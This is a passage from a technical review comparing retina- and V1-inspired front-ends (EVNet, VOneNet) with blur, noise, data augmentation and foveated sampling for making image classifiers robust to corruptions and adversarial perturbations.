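| VOneNet + PRIME | 42.1% | 28.7% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 74.0% |
| EVNet + PRIME | 42.7% | 30.7% | 53.2% | 44.2% | 72.0% |

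EVNet beats the plain ResNet-50 by 9.3 points, and nearly three quarters of that gain comes from its performance on the attacks. It leads VOneNet by 1.6 points but scores 2.5 points lower on clean images.

The attack average covers a very wide range of strengths. With changes of up to 1/255 per pixel, ResNet-50 kept 0.4% accuracy, VOneNet 30.4% and EVNet 38.8%. At 4/255, VOneNet and EVNet fell to 1.2% and 3.0%, and at 16/255 both were at zero. The retina therefore helps at strengths that VOneNet could already partly withstand, but barely raises the strength at which the network fails. The front-end's measured benefit also depends on which strengths are included. When Piper and colleagues dropped the two strongest attacks of each kind, EVNet's lead over ResNet-50 on the robustness score grew from 9.3 points to 15.1.

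The attacks used gradients computed through every stage of the front-end, averaging ten at each step to cope with the noise. Averaging 64 made the attacks only marginally stronger, and they stopped improving after about 32 steps. These results are reasonable evidence against gradient masking, but they don't include a comparison with the noise turned off, which was the most persuasive check on VOneNet.

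On corrupted images, EVNet scored 10.4 points higher than ResNet-50 for noise and about 3 to 4 points higher for blur and digital faults. It did worse on weather, where ResNet-50 scored 36.1%, VOneNet 32.6% and EVNet 30.6%, although one might expect light adaptation and contrast normalisation to help in fog. As the M cell example shows, the normalisation compensates for only part of a fall in contrast, and the noise can still drown out weak responses.

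A comparison with the earlier version of the same design also suggests that noise is to blame. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) tested an EVNet without added noise on Tiny ImageNet. This version took its filter sizes directly from a physiological study and normalised contrast only in the M channel. It improved on the plain network in every category of corruption, including weather. This isn't a clean test of the noise, because the images were smaller and the back-end was a ResNet-18.

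The retina and V1 blocks also improved accuracy on corrupted images when placed in front of other CNNs, but with a larger loss of clean accuracy. With EfficientNet-B0, a compact CNN designed by automated search, the front-end raised accuracy on corrupted images from 30.3% to 34.1% but cut clean accuracy from 68.1% to 61.4%. With CORnet-Z, a small network modelled on the ventral stream, accuracy rose from 18.0% to 21.3% on corrupted images and fell from 53.2% to 44.7% on clean ones. Piper and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet-B0 loses accuracy on clean images because its design is so closely adapted to ordinary ImageNet pictures.

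### Against data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images to make them more varied. PRIME, a data augmentation method, applies random transformations that leave the object recognisable, and draws them from distributions that are as spread out as possible. Piper and colleagues trained their finished networks with PRIME for another 50 passes through the data, which doubled the training. Some of the benefit may come from the extra passes.

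PRIME alone brought ResNet-50 to 36.5%, slightly above EVNet without PRIME, and also raised clean accuracy. It added more than EVNet's front-end on corruptions (13.5 points against 2.8) but less under attack (6 points against 20).

Combining EVNet with PRIME gave the highest score in the comparison, 6.2 points above PRIME alone. About nine tenths of that gain came from adversarial attacks. On corruptions, the front-end added 0.6 of a point to PRIME's result, which is little more than the variation between training runs. So once a network has been trained with good augmentation, this front-end mainly helps against small adversarial changes. For a classifier that has to handle snow and camera noise, PRIME alone would be better, because adding the front-end lowers clean accuracy by four points.

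For robustness to attacks, adversarial training is the fairer comparison. EVNet with PRIME was 30.7% accurate under attack, against 31.3% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, but it was about 10 points more accurate on clean images and 21 points more accurate on corrupted ones. This is the strongest practical result for the design, though the attack average includes many weak attacks.

Training with PRIME data augmentation removes most of the remaining difference between EVNet and VOneNet. With PRIME, the simulated retina raises accuracy by 2 points under adversarial attack, does not improve it on corrupted images or images in other styles, and lowers it by 2 points on clean images.

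### Which stages matter

Piper and colleagues then removed one component at a time and retrained, with two runs for each version. The figures below use only the two weaker attacks of each kind, so they are higher than those in the first table.

| Network | Robustness score | Attacks | Corruptions | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.5% | 16.4% | 39.1% | 75.4% |
| VOneNet | 42.7% | 50.5% | 40.4% | 72.9% |
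| EVNet, complete | 44.6% | 53.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| without the V1 block | 44.3% | 51.8% | 42.7% | 71.6% |
| without retinal noise | 42.6% | 48.5% | 41.9% | 72.6% |
| without M cells | 44.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% | 70.3% |
| without contrast normalisation | 44.4% | 53.5% | 41.7% | 70.7% |
| without light adaptation | 44.3% | 55.1% | 40.4% | 69.8% |
| without P cells | 38.4% | 46.7% | 34.9% | 60.7% |

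Removing the V1 block, which this line of work began with, lowered the score by 0.3 points. Without the block, the network did better on corrupted and clean images and worse only under adversarial attack.

Piper and colleagues describe the two blocks as cumulative, with the retina handling changes in brightness and contrast and V1 handling changes in position and polarity. The ablation gives little support for this. Over the plain ResNet-50, the V1 block alone gains 13.2 points and the retina alone gains 14.8. If they did separate jobs, the two together should gain about 28 points, but they gain 15.1, so adding either block to the other gains less than 2 points.

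The noise row also weakens the claim. This version keeps the retinal filters but adds all the noise after V1, as in VOneNet. It scores 42.6%, almost the same as VOneNet's 42.7%, though it does better on corruptions and worse under attack. EVNet's advantage under attack therefore depends on adding noise earlier, not on the retinal filtering itself.

Removing the P cells, which left the network with one coarse greyscale channel, was the only ablation that did serious damage. This is hardly surprising, since a photograph classifier needs colour and fine detail.

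The 2024 experiments give more support to the idea that each stage contributes. On Tiny ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 back-end, the V1 block raised accuracy on corrupted images by 10.3% relative to the plain network, the retina by 12.7%, and both together by 18.1%. With VGG16, an older CNN, the figures were 2.8%, 13.7% and 20.7%. The gains from the two blocks roughly added up in these experiments. On ImageNet, the corresponding relative gains were 3% for the V1 block, 9% for the retina and 7% for both. Piper and colleagues changed the image size, the noise and the retinal block between the two papers, so it isn't possible to say which change made the gains shrink and stop adding up.

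### Does a closer match to V1 help?

Piper and colleagues also measured how closely several ablated versions matched V1. Removing contrast normalisation lowered the match to V1's response properties from 0.826 to 0.768, and removing the M cells lowered it to 0.763. Both changes returned surround suppression to about VOneNet's level, but neither made the network less robust. The version without P cells had the best match, 0.845, and the worst robustness score of any EVNet. Within this family of networks, then, a closer match to V1 did not go with greater robustness.

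Barbulescu and colleagues hold the opposite view, and in their title they call matching V1 "necessary" for the improvement. Their evidence is the uniform-sampling test described earlier, in which the version with measured distributions was also 7.85% better on corruptions than the plain ResNet-18. In the original VOneNet, with full-size images and the noise switched on, switching to uniform sampling had made little difference.

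Barbulescu and colleagues sorted the filters in both versions by spatial frequency and size, then compared the weights that the trained layers gave each group. Groups present in both versions had similar weights (r = 0.75). To estimate each group's influence on the rest of the network, the researchers multiplied its number of filters by its average response and average weight. These influences were almost unrelated between the two versions (r = 0.18). The difference between the versions therefore comes from which filters are in the bank, since the trained layers treated a given kind of filter in much the same way in both.

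The biological filter bank also does not merely discard fine detail, which would help with noisy images. Both versions have similar numbers of fine filters, and the biological one is marginally better on clean images.

These results show that the composition of the filter bank matters, but not that matching biology is "necessary". The experiment compares one biological population with one alternative, uniform sampling, which is crude because it includes fine, small filters. A non-biological bank without those filters might do as well as the monkey data, but nobody in this dispute has tried one. The same research group also reported a counterexample. Its 2024 network with a retina and no V1 block gained more on Tiny ImageNet corruptions (12.7%) than the one with the V1 block (10.3%), even though that block used measured distributions.

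A narrower claim survives: if a front-end consists of Gabor filters, measured distributions are a safe way to choose them.

A front-end's similarity to biology does not necessarily carry over to later layers either. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) examines how networks represent a sequence of video frames. A layer's responses to each frame form a point, and the sequence of points traces a path, which biological vision is thought to straighten. In most of the biologically inspired models tested, the path got straighter from layer to layer. The exception was a model with a VOneNet front-end and a CORnet back-end, where the path became more curved again after the V1 layer.

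### Normalisation and inhibition inside V1

EVNet scored much better than VOneNet on surround suppression, but still only 0.614. Piper and colleagues think that V1 needs normalisation of its own. The usual model is divisive normalisation, which divides each cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours, much like the retinal formula above. Cirincione and colleagues added it to VOneNet in 2022, and Piper and colleagues report that this improved both the match to V1 and accuracy on corruptions. In 2021, Baidya and colleagues had instead combined several variants of the V1 model to resist more kinds of corruption. EVNet lost little without its retinal normalisation, so the 2022 test would be worth repeating with noise, attacks and modern augmentation all in place.

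In push-pull inhibition, a V1 cell that responds to a light bar at some position is also actively suppressed by a dark bar there. EVNet includes this implicitly, without a separate step, because the step would leave the signal unchanged. If x is the response of a cell that prefers light, then −x is the response of its opposite, and subtracting the positive part of the second from the positive part of the first gives max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0) = x.

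Other researchers have built push-pull into trained layers, where it does change the result. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) is the latest version and applies it to transformers. Standard attention computes a similarity score for every pair of patches and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, three patches with scores of 2, 0 and −2 get weights of 87%, 12% and 2%. The inhibited version also computes reverse weights, which are largest for the least similar patches. It multiplies these by a strength that starts at 1 and changes during training, then subtracts them from the original weights. It sets any negative results to practically zero and rescales the rest. In the example, the first patch ends up with all the weight.

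Adding this inhibition to a small vision transformer barely changed ImageNet accuracy (79.0% against 78.9%) and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions, from 39.4% to 40.4%. On a second transformer the gain was 0.7 points. Van der Wal and colleagues also report lower relative error on corrupted images. These gains are small, but they come without losing accuracy on clean images, whereas VOneNet and EVNet both lose accuracy there. However, the inhibition is not a front-end, because it acts in every layer. It also acts between patches rather than between light and dark bars, and its resemblance to V1 is loose.

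### Retinal filters on other networks

Some recent work puts simpler retinal models in front of stronger networks, or reports much larger gains than EVNet. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It models gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between neighbouring cells. Every pixel is a light receptor, and current flows between neighbours in proportion to their voltage difference, which smooths the image. After a simulated 300 milliseconds, the peak voltage at each position becomes the input to an ordinary CNN.

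On greyscale CIFAR-10 images under PGD attack, three CNNs with this filter kept between 44% and 68% accuracy, while accuracy with simple defences such as JPEG compression fell to about 10%. Adding random black and white pixels to the training images raised two of the three to over 83%, against a baseline of about 89%. But these attacks computed their gradients without including the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote it so that gradients could pass through, the filter no longer protected the networks.

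They defend the original set-up by arguing that the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. That may be true of the brain, but it doesn't constrain an attacker who has the network's code. This is the kind of false robustness that Athalye and colleagues warned about, so EVNet's 38.8% at 1/255 deserves more trust than the much higher numbers here.

Piper and colleagues tested only CNN back-ends. Stracke, Nimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations*, tested a retinal filter on a wider range of networks, including a transformer, though on a different task: labelling every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. The networks were trained on clear daytime pictures and tested on pictures taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

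The filter blurs the image five times in succession, averages the five results and subtracts that average from the original, which leaves edges and removes overall brightness. One version first converts the colours into black-white, red-green and blue-yellow channels. The filter includes no noise and is not fitted to cells. Most of its output is close to zero, and setting the smallest 60 to 70% of values to exactly zero hardly affected accuracy, so a camera chip that did this filtering itself could transmit much less data.

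The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a share of the total area they cover. Averaged over all the adverse conditions, with the best version of the filter for each network, it rose from 23.6% to 34.6% for DeepLabv3+, from 25.7% to 29.2% for UPerNet and from 42.1% to 46.8% for Mask2Former. It fell from 41.1% to 38.9% for SegFormer, the transformer-based network, and from 72.0% to 68.4% for InternImage, by far the strongest of the five.

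In Stracke and colleagues' own results, adding the filter cost SegFormer 5.9 points in fog and InternImage 2.7, and both lost about 3 to 4 points in snow. These losses contradict their claim that the filter helps "across architectures" in fog and snow. Without the filter, SegFormer was no better than Mask2Former, which gained from it, so the strength of the plain network can't fully explain the difference.

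## Are the gains due to biology, or to blur and noise?

A simulated retina or V1 has filters that average over many pixels, which can weaken fine detail, and noise that hides faint signals. Neither effect requires knowledge of the brain, and a plain blur with added random noise might produce both with less computation.

The argument for blur is that brain-like stages favour coarse detail and many of the perturbations that fool networks consist of fine detail, so any low-pass filter (one that keeps coarse detail and removes fine detail) should give the same gain. The match to the brain would then be incidental. The evidence for the first two claims is fairly good, but the claim about low-pass filters holds only on small images and for some corruptions.

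### What a blur removes

Any image is a sum of striped patterns that differ in spatial frequency, orientation and strength. The Fourier transform calculates how strong each pattern is. On a grid of pixels, the finest possible pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, so its spatial frequency is 0.5 cycles per pixel.

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, using weights that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A pattern of frequency f then keeps this share of its contrast:

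share kept = exp(−2π²σ²f²)

A Gaussian blur with σ = 2 pixels keeps about 97% of the contrast in a pattern that repeats every 50 pixels (0.02 cycles per pixel), but under 1% in one that repeats every 4 pixels (0.25 cycles per pixel). In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the coarse pattern might belong to the outline of a dog and the fine one to its fur.

If an attacker adds the fine pattern at a strength of 1/255, the blur reduces it to about 0.007/255 and hardly changes the dog's outline. An attacker who knows about the blur can use the coarse pattern instead, and 97% of it gets through. So blur protects a network against this attacker only if coarse perturbations do less harm than fine ones of the same size.

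Ordinary networks depend heavily on fine detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures with everything but the fine detail removed. The networks still reached over 50% accuracy, although the remaining detail was nearly invisible to people.

### Training a network towards mouse V1

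Much of the evidence about frequency comes from neural regularisation, which uses brain recordings during training and adds no front-end. In *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019) showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded thousands of V1 cells at once. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the cells' responses were, on a scale from −1 to 1. Single responses were very noisy, so they compared the outputs of a model fitted to the recordings instead.

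They then trained a ResNet-18 to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and to reproduce the mouse similarities at the same time:

loss = classification error + α × [arctanh(S network) − arctanh(S mouse)]²

The two S values measure how similar the same two photographs are in the network's layers and in the mouse, and α sets how much the match counts. The arctanh stretches values near −1 and 1, so mismatches there add more to the loss.

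Under the strongest random noise, this network scored about 50%, compared with about 20% for the plain one. Resistance to attack improved less. The median change per pixel needed to cause an error rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034, which is still less than one brightness step (1/255, or 0.0039). For the best adversarially trained network in the comparison, the median was 0.029.

Li and colleagues also shuffled the mouse similarities and trained another network on them. That network needed a change of 0.0030, so the shuffled data produced more than half of the gain under attack. Similarities taken from a V1-like layer of another CNN gave 0.0028. Part of the benefit must therefore come from giving the network any second goal of this kind. In a later experiment with monkey V1, *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022) found that real and shuffled recordings gave accuracies within 0.4%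 of each other, but the real ones gave more resistance to attack.

Four years after the mouse experiment, several of the same researchers looked for what the real recordings had contributed. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, attacked the networks and applied the Fourier transform to the smallest perturbations that worked. They then found the frequency below which half of a perturbation's power lies. For the plain ResNet-18 it was 0.442 cycles per pixel, and for the mouse-regularised one 0.316. The attacks on the mouse-regularised network also had to be larger, 3.09/255 on average against 1.34/255. (These attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which takes a bigger change than producing any error.)

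They also built a more direct test from hybrid images, which combine the coarse patterns of one picture, say a ship, with the fine patterns of another, say a dog. The mixing frequency is the boundary between the two, so raising it adds more of the ship and removes more of the dog. The reversal frequency is the mixing frequency at which a network is equally likely to give either label, and a lower value means a stronger reliance on coarse detail. It was 0.528 of the highest frequency the pixels can represent for the plain network and 0.371 for the mouse-regularised one.

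Monkey data produced a weaker effect than mouse data. A network that Li and colleagues trained to predict monkey V1 responses had a half-power frequency of 0.306, against 0.316 for its plain counterpart, and a reversal frequency of 0.376, against 0.426. They attribute the difference between species to how the animals viewed the pictures. Mouse V1 cells prefer about 0.04 cycles per degree and the pictures spanned 67.5 degrees, so the preferred frequency was about 2.7 cycles per picture. Monkey V1 cells prefer about 2.43 cycles per degree and the pictures spanned 6.7 degrees, so it was about 16.3 cycles per picture.

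The monkey result matters for VOneNet and EVNet because both front-ends model primate vision. The monkey-regularised network still took larger perturbations to fool than its plain counterpart (2.64/255 against 1.93/255), although it shifted only slightly towards coarse detail. Li and colleagues suspect that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that aren't coarse.

### Replacing the mouse with pixels

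If mouse V1 mostly contributes a preference for coarse detail, a simpler method should be able to supply the same preference. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) reports a correlation of r = 0.83 between the mouse similarities and similarities calculated directly from the pixels of the same photographs.

Training a network to match the raw pixel similarities helped against random noise and one of the attacks, but not against perturbations that Attias and colleagues computed on a substitute network. They then simplified the targets. Pairs of photographs with a similarity above a threshold, usually 0.8, got a target of 1, pairs below −0.8 got −1, and all other pairs got 0. This version was as robust as the mouse-regularised network to random noise and both attacks, without using any recordings.

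Like the mouse-regularised network, it was no more robust than the plain network to SimBA, a black-box attack that changes one pixel or one pattern at a time. In both cases, the perturbations that fooled the network had shifted towards coarse patterns.

Coarse detail probably explains why pixels can substitute for V1. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so two photographs match pixel by pixel mainly when their broad areas of light and dark coincide. Li and colleagues found roughly the same in the mouse data, where a few coarse patterns accounted for most of the similarity structure.

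The result is strong evidence that the mouse recordings are unnecessary, at least on CIFAR-10 and for the attacks tested, all of which were black-box. It doesn't necessarily apply to VOneNet, which gets its V1 properties from fixed filters and noise.

### Blur as a control

Li and colleagues also tested blur directly by putting a fixed Gaussian blur (σ = 1.5 pixels) in front of a ResNet-18 and training the network on colour CIFAR-10. For comparison, they built a second network whose first stage kept only the 512 of 3,072 directions along which the training images varied most. They chose both settings so that clean accuracy stayed around 90%, similar to that of published robust networks.

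They then compared these two networks with six ordinary ones, seven trained to resist attacks, and two trained to resist corruptions. All the robust networks were more vulnerable to coarse perturbations, relative to fine ones, than the ordinary networks were. The larger this shift, the larger the perturbation needed to fool them. None of these networks was trained with brain data, so a preference for coarse detail can come from several kinds of training.

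To test how much robustness blur alone could provide, Li and colleagues trained more networks with σ between 1 and 3 pixels. Accuracy on corrupted images first rose with blur and then fell, as the filter began to remove useful detail. When they plotted this accuracy against the reversal frequency, most published robust networks lay close to the curve for blur alone, and the exceptions were those trained specifically for corruptions.

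On ImageNet, blur still helped up to a point, but the other networks fell further from the curve. Two adversarially trained networks did worse on corrupted images than the plain network, despite relying more on coarse detail. Li and colleagues suggest that some robust features of larger images aren't entirely coarse. A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and can hold at most 16 cycles, so all of its content would count as coarse in a 224-pixel photograph. Li and colleagues also added the ImageNet blur to an already trained network, which may have weakened its effect.

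### Gains and losses by type of corruption

Yin and colleagues measured how a low-pass filter affected performance on each kind of corruption. Their ImageNet filter kept only a 45 by 45 square of the lowest frequencies, which removed detail finer than about 22 cycles across the image. They compared it with adding random noise of varying strength to every training image.

Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, tested VOneNet on the same kinds of corruption. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to each study's plain network, in percentage points. Yin and colleagues generated their own corrupted images instead of using the benchmark's compressed files, so small differences between columns mean little.

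| Corruption | Low-pass filter | Noise training | VOneNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | +4 | +25 | +2 |
| Glass blur | +18 | +10 | +7 |
| Out-of-focus blur | +8 | +3 | −1 |
| Pixelation | +10 | +3 | +13 |
| JPEG compression | −9 | +4 | +5 |
| Fog | −17 | −10 | −13 |
| Low contrast | −10 | −9 | −8 |

The low-pass filter improves accuracy on corruptions that damage fine detail and reduces it on those that damage coarse detail, such as fog and low contrast. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.2% to 70.8%. VOneNet has a similar pattern of gains and losses, except on out-of-focus blur and JPEG compression. Noise training is an even closer match in direction, though not in size, and the direction differs only on out-of-focus blur.

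Frequency alone doesn't explain how well networks handle fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as the fog corruption. Accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, although it should have risen if only frequency mattered. The researchers think a network can easily learn to ignore fine detail, which carries little of a photograph's power, but needs coarse detail.

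A preference for coarse detail does not always help with noise either. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) studied weight decay, a standard technique that penalises large weights. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it cut the growth of fine-detail patterns in the weights about threefold. The network did over 6% better than an unpenalised one on blurred, low-resolution images, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise. Lu attributes this to the noise affecting all frequencies, including the coarse ones the network relies on. The experiment covers one small dataset, so it is suggestive at most.

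The ImageNet results somewhat support Lu. The 45 by 45 filter passes about 4% of the frequencies in a 224-pixel image, so it should remove about 96% of the power of noise spread evenly across frequencies. But accuracy under Gaussian noise rose by only 4 points.

### Noise as a second explanation

Training on noisy images can make a network prefer coarse detail, even without a filter. For example, a photograph's patterns might be ten times stronger at 4 cycles per picture than at 40. If noise adds the same amount at both, noise twice as strong as the fine pattern is only a fifth as strong as the coarse one. A network trained on such images does better if it relies on the coarse pattern.

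Yin and colleagues added one striped pattern at a time to the test images. A normally trained CIFAR-10 network made many errors on all but the lowest-frequency patterns. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced errors on high-frequency patterns but slightly increased them on the lowest-frequency ones.

VOneNet adds noise after its filters, but the noise probably works in a similar way, since training the network without it removed most of the gain under attack and most of the loss in fog. The filters must matter too, because the same noise protected a plain ResNet-50 less than half as well. But the filters don't need to be biological if Su and Kempe's result with wavelets holds beyond small images.

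Li and colleagues left noisy networks out of their 2023 survey, arguing that such defences usually rely on masked gradients. The worry is fair in general, but a VOneNet trained with noise kept more than half of its gain when Dapello and colleagues tested it without noise. The survey therefore excludes a kind of network that the frequency account still has to explain.

### The reply from mixed frequencies

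Machiraju and colleagues argue that biologically inspired networks differ from networks that merely favour coarse detail. They tested four: VOneNet, a mouse-regularised network, a network with sharp sampling at the centre of gaze, and CNNF, whose later layers send signals back to earlier ones to reconstruct the image. They compared each with its plain counterpart and with two adversarially trained versions.

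Machiraju and colleagues filtered the test images to keep only low frequencies, then added progressively finer detail. Adversarially trained networks did best with coarse detail alone. Biologically inspired networks gained most when the middle frequencies were added, and plain networks gained more than the others from the finest detail. The researchers conclude that a mix of low and middle frequencies makes the biologically inspired networks robust to both attacks and corruptions.

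Fog is the main example. VOneNet scored 30.4% in fog, compared with 7.0% for a network adversarially trained at 4/255. The mouse-regularised network scored 71.6% against 64.9%, and CNNF scored 89.5% against 62.3%. Results for low contrast were similar.

Adversarially trained networks do exceptionally badly in fog, though, so they are easy to beat there. VOneNet and the mouse-regularised network both scored well below their plain counterparts, which reached 43.4% and 88.3%. Only CNNF, the network with feedback, clearly beat its plain counterpart in fog and at low contrast, where accuracy rose from 59.9% to 90.1%. The network with foveated sampling roughly matched its counterpart on both. So the claim about fog holds for feedback, but the two V1-based networks lose accuracy in fog, much as networks with a low-pass filter or noise training would be expected to.

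Barbulescu and colleagues provide a better argument for biology, with a V1 front-end that had no noise. On Tiny ImageNet it raised accuracy from 31.7% to 36.8% under JPEG compression, from 23.2% to 27.3% in snow and from 22.6% to 27.2% under one kind of random noise. It gained less than a point on each of the four kinds of blur and 1.2 points in fog, and lost 0.4 of a point at low contrast. A blur filter gives big gains on blurred images and big losses in fog, so this front-end isn't acting as a simple blur.

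### Changing the frequency bias directly

All the evidence linking spatial frequency to robustness in brain-regularised networks is correlational. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tried to separate the two. They started with networks from an earlier study, which had used brain scans of people viewing photographs to train a late layer of each network to resemble one of seven areas of the human visual cortex. Networks matched to later areas resisted adversarial attacks better than those matched to V1. Training with shuffled scans or random signals didn't give this benefit.

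They examined the coarsest detail, below 3.5 cycles per picture, and a band between 28 and 56 cycles per picture that Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, had found critical for human object recognition. On a 224-pixel picture, a blur with σ = 1.5 pixels still passes half of the contrast at 28 cycles and 6% at 56, so some gains that the earlier blur experiments credited to coarse detail might have come from this "human channel".

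Across the brain-matched and control networks, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the human channel. The correlation for the coarsest detail was 0.87.

Shao and colleagues then trained ordinary networks to have each bias. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they left one band intact and scrambled the positions of the patterns outside it, which destroys the structure of those patterns but keeps their strength. The networks shifted towards the intended band. Favouring the human channel made them less robust, especially when 50% of the images were altered. Favouring coarse detail gave modest gains at best, even though the shift was much larger than in the brain-matched networks. Favouring both bands at once, the closest imitation of the brain-matched profile, also lowered robustness. Few of these networks became more similar to the brain scans.

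Shao and colleagues conclude that the frequency shift is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. That is the best-supported reading so far for networks matched to higher visual areas, but their result is weaker evidence about front-ends. Their networks could still use fine detail in every test image, whereas a fixed blur removes it. A bias learned from altered training images may also protect less than a filter in the network itself. It also remains unclear what the brain scans contribute, if not the change in frequency. Shao and colleagues suggest that the scans arrange the network's responses so that categories become easier to separate, but this experiment doesn't test that.

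### Which controls separate biology from filtering

Researchers can test whether a gain depends on biology by building a control model that keeps only one simple ingredient of the original design, such as blur or noise. If the control does as well as the original, the biology was unnecessary for that gain.

| Control | What equal performance would mean | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled brain data | Any extra training goal is enough | Li and colleagues (2019), *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Shao and colleagues |
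| Similarities between pixels | The recordings are unnecessary | Attias and colleagues |
| A fixed blur or low-pass filter | Losing fine detail is enough | Li and colleagues (2023), Yin and colleagues |
| A frequency bias learned from altered images | Relying on the right frequencies is enough | Shao and colleagues |
| Noise in a plain network or in its training images | Noise is enough | Dapello and colleagues, Yin and colleagues |
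| V1-style filters in unbiological proportions | The measured distributions are unnecessary | Dapello and colleagues, Barbulescu and colleagues |

None of these papers tested blur and noise together against a V1 front-end. Such a test would put a blur in front of a ResNet-50, with its strength chosen to match VOneNet's preference for coarse detail, and add noise of the same size as VOneNet's after it. Both networks would need the same training on ImageNet, similar clean accuracy, and attacks that average the gradient over many draws of the noise. A second run with the noise off would separate the effect of the filters from that of the noise. If the blurred and noisy network matched VOneNet, the Gabor filters would add nothing that a much simpler filter couldn't. Su and Kempe's wavelet network comes closest to this test, but they ran it on CIFAR-10, where blur already explains the most.

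## What does a network gain from a sharp centre and a coarse surround?

The front-ends and blurs described so far treat every part of an image alike, whereas the eye samples densely at the point of gaze and more coarsely around it. Blauch, Alvarez and Konkle (2026) estimate in *FOVI* that V1 would be 1.2 metres long, about 25 times its actual length, if it gave the whole visual field as much space as it gives the centre of gaze. If it kept its present size and had the same peak resolution everywhere, people would have a field of view only 3 degrees wide.

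Foveation samples an image finely at the centre and coarsely in the surround. This lets a network combine fine central detail with a wide view while using fewer pixels and less computation, much as uneven sampling in the eye saves cortex. Experiments on whether foveation also makes networks more robust vary widely in quality.

### How densely to sample

A standard formula for cortical magnification at eccentricity r is

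M(r) = 1/(r + a)

The smaller the constant a, in degrees, the more steeply magnification M falls away from the centre and the stronger the foveation. If a is very large, M hardly changes and the sampling is close to uniform.

Adding up the magnification from the centre outwards gives the distance along the cortex:

w(r) = ∫₀ʳ ds/(s + a) = ln(r + a) − ln(a)

Equal steps along the cortex are therefore equal steps in ln(r + a). With a = 1 degree and a field that reaches 15 degrees from the point of gaze, the total distance is ln 16, and half of that, ln 4, corresponds to r = 3 degrees. So half of the steps from centre to edge fall within 3 degrees, a disc with (3/15)² = 4% of the area. Four equal steps would end at 1, 3, 7 and 15 degrees, each covering twice as many degrees as the one before.

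The share of samples in that disc is less than half, because the rings near the centre are short and hold fewer samples. If the spacing around each ring equals the spacing between rings, the density of samples is proportional to M(r)², and the number within r degrees is proportional to

N(r) = ∫₀ʳ s/(s + a)² ds = ln((r + a)/a) + a/(r + a) − 1

N(3) is 0.64 and N(15) is 1.84, so about 35% of all samples fall within 3 degrees. A uniform grid would put 4% there.

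A uniform grid of 4,096 samples, as many as in a 64 by 64 image, would space them 0.42 degrees apart everywhere. The foveated layout uses the same number of samples but spaces them 0.05 degrees apart at the centre and 0.85 degrees apart at the edge. It is finer than the grid out to about 7 degrees from the centre, which is a fifth of the area, and coarser beyond that. Foveation should therefore help when the object lies within that central area and hurt when it lies outside.

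### What each method distorts

The simplest method is a blur that gets stronger with eccentricity. It removes fine detail from the surround but leaves every pixel in its place, so shapes keep their proportions. It saves no computation, because the network still processes the full grid.

Log-polar resampling builds a new image whose axes are ln(r + a) and the angle around the fixation point, with the same number of angles at every radius. If a were zero, enlarging an object about the fixation point would only shift it along one axis, and rotating it would only shift it along the other, which would suit a CNN because it applies the same filters at every position. But the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a has to be positive, and then the spacing around the ring and the spacing outwards can't match at every radius. If a = 1 and the two spacings are equal at 15 degrees from the centre, then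 at 0.1 degrees the samples are about ten times closer together around the ring than outwards. A vertical edge above the fixation point and a vertical edge beside it also have different orientations in the new image, so a single filter can't detect both.

Other methods warp the picture like a fisheye lens, giving the centre more room in an ordinary rectangular image. Objects stay roughly upright and the network needs no changes, but the warp distorts the surround. According to Blauch and colleagues, filters on the warped image cover patches of the scene that stretch away from the centre, whereas the receptive fields they should imitate are roughly circular once mapped onto the cortex.

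A transformer takes a list of patches that don't have to form a rectangular grid, so the patches can be small near the fixation point and large further out. Each patch becomes a token, a fixed-length list of numbers, so an outer token summarises a larger region in the same number of values.

### Convolving on an uneven grid

FOVI, short for foveated vision interface, avoids the warping by not using a rectangular image. Its sensor places rings at equal steps of ln(r + a), then spaces the samples on each ring to match the distance between rings. In the example above, the outermost ring would hold about 111 samples and the ring at 1 degree about 59. These samples lie evenly on a curved surface but can't on a flat sheet. Cutting that surface along the vertical midline and flattening the halves roughly reproduces the map of the visual field in the two halves of V1.

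An ordinary convolution needs a grid because its filters are square. FOVI replaces the square with the k samples nearest to a given point, with distance measured along the curved surface. These neighbourhoods are small in the fovea and large in the periphery.

The neighbours lie in a slightly different pattern at each position, so Blauch and colleagues learn one reference square of weights. They use each neighbour's distance along the surface and its direction in the visual field to find its position in the square, and read off the weight there. Because the direction comes from the visual field, a filter for vertical edges detects vertical edges everywhere. Making the reference square twice as fine as the neighbourhood raised ImageNet accuracy by about 3%.

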